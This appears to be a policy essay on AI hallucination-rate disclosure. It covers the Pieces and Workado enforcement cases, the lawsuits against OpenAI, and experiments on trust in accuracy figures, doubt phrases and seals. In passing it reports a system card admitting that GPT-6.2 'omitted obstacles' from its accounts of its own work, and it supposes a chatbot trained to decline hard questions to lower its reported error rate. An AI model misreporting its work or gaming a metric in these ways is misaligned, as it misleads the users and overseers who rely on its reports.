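None of this applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Articles 13 and 15 will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, a system's classification will depend mainly on the purpose the company intends for it, so a general chatbot won't count as high-risk just because people ask it for medical advice.

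### Pieces Technologies and a rate below one in 100,000

The duty not to mislead customers is older than any AI law and applies to companies of all sizes. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI writes documentation for hospitals, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. These are the same rate written in two ways. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate" and said they could have deceived hospitals.

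Very few companies could prove a rate that low. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 documents and find no severe hallucinations. At two minutes per document, this would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's full-time work. Software could check them faster, but one false alarm in 10,000 documents would raise the measured rate to ten times the advertised limit.

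Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figures. According to HIPAA Journal, it also pointed out that there was no industry-wide classification of such hallucinations. The lack of a classification is a fair defence against the charge that the number was false, but it makes the number less useful to a hospital, because a company that decides for itself which errors are "severe" can make its severe error rate almost as low as it likes.

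The Texas attorney general and Pieces settled in September 2024, so no court decided whether the company's hallucination rate was accurate. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Pieces paid none, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). For five years, Pieces must clearly disclose its metrics in advertising, consistent with an independent auditor's findings, and avoid false or misleading claims. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could end the agreement after one year at the company's request.

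### Workado's 98.3%

Workado sold a detector meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and at one time charged $49 a month for unlimited use. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* traces the accuracy figure to students in Norway. They had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, trained it to recognise AI-written research abstracts and released it for free. The 98.3% came from their tests on academic text, but Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing.

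The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. Workado's 98.3% was a real result for a different task, and the company had run no tests of its own on the kinds of text its customers submitted.

The FTC's own summary was also a little misleading. Its press release gave the detector's accuracy on general text as 53%, but according to the complaint, that was the share of AI-written texts the detector caught. If half the texts were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, it correctly recognised about 96% of the human-written ones. That figure matters to a student worried about being falsely accused of cheating, while a teacher trying to catch AI essays would care more about the 53%. Neither figure comes close to justifying Workado's claim for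 the product as a whole.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Workado became final in August 2025. It imposes no fine, but for 20 years Workado can't make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected uses, records of any steps to avoid overlap with training data, and any results that contradict its claims. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement.

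Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish its detectors' effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient. The FTC's analysis of the draft order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), had described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order mentions such a provision by name but doesn't contain it. Workado therefore has to keep its evidence ready for the FTC but doesn't have to show it to customers.

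How much evidence a company needs is still unsettled. Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects that companies will need information about how they tested and trained the model. The Workado order's list of records is a useful guide for any company that advertises a percentage, including legal research vendors that promise "hallucination-free" citations.

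### The state suits against OpenAI

Whether a company misled people is harder to decide when it called a product "safe" without giving a number. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

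OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The allegations remain unproven. If the cases go to trial, the states will probably ask for OpenAI's internal test results and compare them with what it told the public.

### Why a chatbot's hallucination rate can stay private

Suppose a company finds that its new chatbot gives a wrong answer to 6% of everyday medical questions. The company makes no claims about the chatbot's accuracy and wants to keep the result private.

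| Law | Does the company have to publish the 6%? |
|---|---|
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | No. Wrong medical answers are not among the kinds of catastrophic incident the laws cover. |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | No, but the AI Office could ask for the company's evaluation results. |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Only if the company sells the chatbot for a high-risk use, and not before December 2027. The figure would go mainly to the organisations that use it. |
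| Consumer protection law | Usually not, unless leaving it out makes something else the company says misleading. |

The company could therefore stay silent, even if the errors eventually harmed more than 50 people one at a time. If it advertised an error rate of 1%, it could face enforcement action, as Pieces and Workado did. None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to keep publishing the share of responses with a major error, as it had done for GPT-5.2.

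There are good reasons to regulate catastrophic risks first. Nobody can undo a pandemic, and outsiders can't safely test whether a model would help cause one, while users can notice some hallucinations and switch to another product. But this argument is weak for errors that users can't recognise, such as a plausible but wrong dose, and people rely on chatbots most for subjects they don't know well.

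### The case for compulsory public reports

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms, including social networks, must publish figures twice a year on how they moderate content, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. No similar rule requires companies to report how often their chatbots give wrong answers.

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed that AI developers publish regular reports modelled on those of social media companies, and that someone other than the company decide what the reports contain. If every company had to report the same measures on the same dates, none could quietly omit a bad result. This would help consumers who don't realise that a missing figure may be bad news, like the shoppers who bought unlabelled salad dressings. California's legislature made a similar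 argument when it passed SB 53. It found voluntary reporting inconsistent and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but left most of the format to the companies.

Germany's experience shows how a disclosure law can produce misleading numbers. From 2018, large social networks had to report complaints about illegal content. For the first half of that year, YouTube and Twitter each reported more than 200,000 complaints, while Facebook reported complaints about only 1,704 pieces of content. Facebook counted only complaints submitted through a special form, which it had made hard to find. In 2019, the German authorities fined it €2 million for incomplete reporting. An AI company could similarly report a misleadingly low hallucination rate by choosing easy questions or defining hallucination narrowly, unless the law specified both the questions and the definition.

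But fixed rules go out of date. If a law had named a benchmark in 2024, companies might still be reporting near-perfect scores on it today. A regulator could instead set the definitions and update the test questions every year, but it would need staff who understand how such tests fail.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large companies. If people spend 15 minutes checking each of 1,000 responses, a report takes 250 hours. Two reports a year would take about a quarter of one full-time job. Specialist graders, several languages and many products would multiply this, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue could still afford it. A start-up might not be able to, so a revenue threshold like California's would make sense.

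Legal caution is a more serious problem. A plaintiff can quote in court any admission in a system card, such as OpenAI's that GPT-6.2 more often omitted obstacles. If companies expect lawsuits over what they publish, their lawyers will probably cut such admissions, and staff may avoid tests that could produce embarrassing results. A reporting law could then give readers one standard number but fewer of the candid details that companies now volunteer.

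SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this risk, and a law on hallucination rates could include a similar one. The exception should protect a company that measures honestly and turns out to be wrong, but not one that runs ten tests and reports only the best result. To tell the two apart, a regulator would need a record of every run, much like the records Workado now has to keep.

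In the United States, a reporting law would also have to survive a free-speech challenge. California once required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A law requiring companies to report a measured error rate would probably have a better chance, because an error rate is more factual. The law would be more vulnerable if it also made companies explain which political answers they consider false.

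## How people respond to disclosed error rates and safety claims

Requiring companies to publish error rates would do little good if readers ignored or misunderstood them. Disclosure helps when it brings trust closer to what is warranted, raising it for reliable products and lowering it for unreliable ones. An experiment that finds only that a figure or label "increases trust" hasn't shown that disclosure helps.

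Few experiments, if any, have tested how people respond to the hallucination rates that AI companies publish. The closest evidence comes from experiments on accuracy figures, expressions of doubt and certification labels. Many of these experiments used fictional products or models that are now old.

### Reported trust, reliance and correct reliance

Reported trust is how much people say they trust a system in a questionnaire. Reliance is how often they act on its answers. Correct reliance is how often they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones.

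Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers, and 20 are wrong. The table shows what might happen with no warning, with a general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes, and with a warning only on the answers with the lowest confidence.

| Warning | Reported trust (1 to 10) | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 86 | 72 | 6 | 78 |
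| General | 5 | 76 | 67 | 11 | 78 |
| On doubtful answers only | 5 | 76 | 70 | 14 | 84 |

The general warning lowers reported trust and reliance but leaves the number of correct decisions unchanged, because the user rejects five more wrong answers and five more right ones. The warning may still be worth giving if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does three times as much harm, for example, the total harm falls from 50 units to 40. If the warning had instead made the user reject ten more answers at random, most of those would have been right, and the number of correct decisions would have dropped to about 71.

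The two warnings have the same effect on reported trust and on the number of answers accepted. A researcher who measured only those two things would miss that one warning is clearly better.

### What an accuracy figure does

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on accuracy figures. The researchers asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in 40 real speed dates had wanted to see their date again. People made a guess, saw a model's prediction and could then change their guess. Some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests, while others got no figure. All the figures were true, because the researchers had built several models and used dates on which the models made the same predictions.

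People who read that a model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who read 60%, 70% or no figure, although everyone saw the same predictions. It made little difference whether the figure was 90% or 95%, or whether it was 60% or 70%. If people treat hallucination rates similarly, few would behave differently because a company published a rate of 2% instead of 4.2%.

Halfway through the experiment, all participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of the dates so far. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before they learned this, and 1.4% afterwards. In a further experiment with 1,042 people, the model's observed record affected how often they followed it, whatever its stated accuracy. But the stated accuracy still had an effect, even on people who had seen the model do little better than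 chance.

Experience can only partly correct a misleading figure, and chatbot users rarely get a tally of right and wrong answers. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject may never learn that an answer was wrong, so a published figure could keep most of its influence for those questions.

Even a poor accuracy figure can increase trust. In a deception-detection task, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people trusted a model more when they were told it was 50% accurate than when they got no figure, although 50% is no better than chance when there are two possible answers. Explaining the percentage as a frequency removed nearly all of this effect. A company could similarly write "about 6 of every 100 answers contain a major error" instead of "94% accurate".

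Explaining an AI system's accuracy more clearly may not be enough to help people decide when to rely on it. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) explained accuracy with familiar analogies. People understood the figure better but didn't necessarily rely on the system more appropriately.

Accuracy figures seem more useful for choosing between products. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) describe their study as the first experimental evidence on how disclosure affects people's adoption of AI systems. In each round of tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants could delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. Participants saw either no information about quality, each system's accuracy, or both its accuracy and a data quality score.

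Showing people the systems' accuracy didn't change how often they delegated, so a study that measured only reliance would have found no effect. But it made people much better at avoiding bad systems, enough to make up for a doubling in the number of bad systems.

The benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the market. Participants who saw both scores in such a market avoided the bad systems but trusted the good ones too little. They delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned around 20% less than they would have by always delegating.

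These participants saw true figures on a common scale, side by side on one screen. Buyers of real AI products have to compare results from different tests, reported in different documents, so they would probably benefit less.

### When the AI expresses doubt

A company can also disclose unreliability by having the model flag uncertain answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half of the questions. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The researchers chose these answers at random, so they were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

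| Measure | No doubt expressed | First-person doubt in half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 |
| Agreement with its answers | 80.9% | 74.8% |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% |

The small difference in belief could easily be due to chance. People considered the system about as trustworthy as before, but they wanted to use it less and agreed with it less often. They also did better, and an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that this was because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

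The doubts did not indicate which answers were wrong, so they probably helped by making people check. People who saw first-person doubts reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on both kinds of answer, which suggests that occasional doubts made them more careful throughout.

The fictional system was far less accurate than a good current chatbot is on most questions. People who never saw it got 74.2% right, so those who used it when it expressed no doubt would have done better alone. A system that is right 95% of the time would make far fewer errors for people to catch, and random expressions of doubt could do more harm than good.

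Small changes in wording may greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's". The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain". All the percentages are multiples of four, so there may have been only 25 responses per phrase. Gaps between similar phrases could therefore be partly chance.

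Ideally, a model would express doubt only when it has reason to. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) studied how well people can judge answers without such cues. Participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

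People generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have rated the right one higher about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

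Steyvers and colleagues then tested answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and analysed the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did no better at answering the multiple-choice questions themselves.

The medical experiment may have had a better result because its participants could look things up. Most people in the multiple-choice experiments lacked specialist knowledge and had only the model's answer to work with. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning is most useful to someone who can check the answer or ask someone else. A patient who reads "I'm not sure about this dose" can call a pharmacist, but probably couldn't work out the right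 dose alone.

Companies have a commercial reason to avoid expressing doubt. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that people considered an AI system more useful when it expressed high confidence, and were more likely to accept its advice even when the advice was wrong. Low confidence led them to reject good advice. In the paper's medical experiment, participants also wanted to use the low-confidence system less, although it helped them perform better. A company that measures success by how often customers return could conclude that its chatbot should sound more confident.

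### Certificates and seals

Few consumers can assess a test report, so some researchers have proposed labels that show a product has passed an outside check. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labels raise trust, and they rarely measure whether labels help people judge when to rely on a product.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found that labels worked in three studies with 128, 232 and 846 people. Participants read about fictional AI systems, such as one that screens job applications, and some saw a label for "trustworthy AI". In the largest study, the label raised trust in the system's competence by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. It also raised people's intention to use the system. In the second study, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one.

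In the largest study, people who didn't see a label read that the system "has not received a certification label". That sentence may have worked as a warning, so part of the 0.8-point difference could come from lower trust in the unlabelled system. The researchers also found that seeing a labelled system made people trust unlabelled ones less. This could pressure other companies to get certified, but it could also hurt a small company that has a good product but can't afford certification.

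Because the systems were fictional, the studies can't show whether labels help people distinguish good systems from bad ones. A label on a bad system would probably have raised trust just as much, since participants had little other information to judge by.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) found that assurance made almost no difference. In the study, 520 people in Germany imagined they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. The first group got an AI adviser with no assurance. The second group's AI adviser had a certificate from TÜV, a German agency best known for inspecting cars, and the third group's came with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The fourth group got a human adviser.

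Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed trust in the AI adviser or the amount invested. People invested €51,700 on average with no assurance and €56,000 with the proof. The margin of error on that difference is about €7,600, so a modest effect is still possible. People felt they understood the adviser better when it came with a proof, although few of them could have followed one. Learning that the investment had succeeded or failed affected trust much more than either form of assurance.

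Who issues a label may explain some of the disagreement. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but that people trusted the system more if they trusted the institution behind the seal. A seal from an unfamiliar auditor may therefore do little to increase trust at first, even if the audit is good.

People's stated wishes are a poor guide to what will help them. Participants in that study wanted verification seals on AI systems more than any other kind, but understood them least. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2020 survey analysis by Todd and Seay in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said certification was very important when they looked for a financial adviser. In the experiment, however, certification had no significant effect on how much people invested. Interviewees in *Bridging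 the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) also disagreed about who should do the checking. Some preferred certification by the company itself and others preferred a third party.

Readers can also assume that a seal covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which a seal for online shops raised shoppers' expectations of the products, although it covered the shops' business and security practices, not what they sold. Someone who sees that an AI company passed an audit could similarly conclude that its chatbot gives accurate medical advice, even if the auditors checked only for catastrophic risks.

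### The case against mandated disclosure

Experimenters show people the information, but in ordinary life people have to look for it. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), researchers interviewed people about model cards. One participant compared a standard card to "a summary of an academic paper". Another called it "fantastic for an engineer" but wasn't sure it was what the engineer's client needed. A third pointed out that some people open the documentation only when they run into a problem, and wondered how many would read it all beforehand.

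Some evidence suggests that model cards affect behaviour. *What's documented in AI?* added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads tended to rise. But downloads measure reliance, and a candid card for a bad model ought to reduce them.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that such problems affect nearly all compulsory disclosure, from loan terms to medical consent forms. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they argue that such disclosure rarely informs people or improves their decisions. They blame the politics that make disclosure laws attractive, the incentives of the companies that must comply and, above all, people's limited ability to use the information. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a post about their book, Ben-Shahar concludes that disclosure fails, that no reform can fix it, and that it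 sometimes does more harm than good.

Mandated disclosure could do harm in AI if it replaced stronger rules. A company might answer a customer's complaint by pointing to a warning deep in a 300-page system card, and legislators might think they had dealt with the problem. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) argue in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* that policymakers should decide which problems need regulation and then choose a response that would help.

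The critique of mandatory disclosure is convincing about long consumer documents but too sweeping. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that it leaves out many cases where mandatory disclosure seems to work. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Shoppers also bought less of the fattiest salad dressings once those had to carry labels. In both cases, people got a simple measure when they were choosing.

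Public report cards for hospitals influenced patients' choices, but they also gave hospitals a reason to avoid patients who were likely to do badly. An AI company required to publish its chatbot's hallucination rate could similarly respond by training the chatbot to decline hard questions, so the rate would need to appear next to the share of questions it declined.

Disclosure can also help people who never read it, because journalists, business buyers and regulators may read it for them. Forlini found OpenAI's changes to Astra's stated hallucination rate by comparing archived launch posts. The FTC could compare Workado's 98.3% with the students' published results on other kinds of text. Companies that expect this scrutiny have a reason to be careful even when few customers open the documents. Expert readers also need technical details that would overwhelm a consumer, so companies have to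 write for both.

Consumers can't always count on these readers. Many reports on Astra's puzzle scores repeated a comparison between results from two different harnesses. A law firm that tests a chatbot on its own contracts has little reason to publish what it finds, and its results might not apply to a consumer asking about a tenancy dispute. Regulators usually act after customers have relied on a claim. The FTC's order against Workado came too late for people who had paid for the detector.
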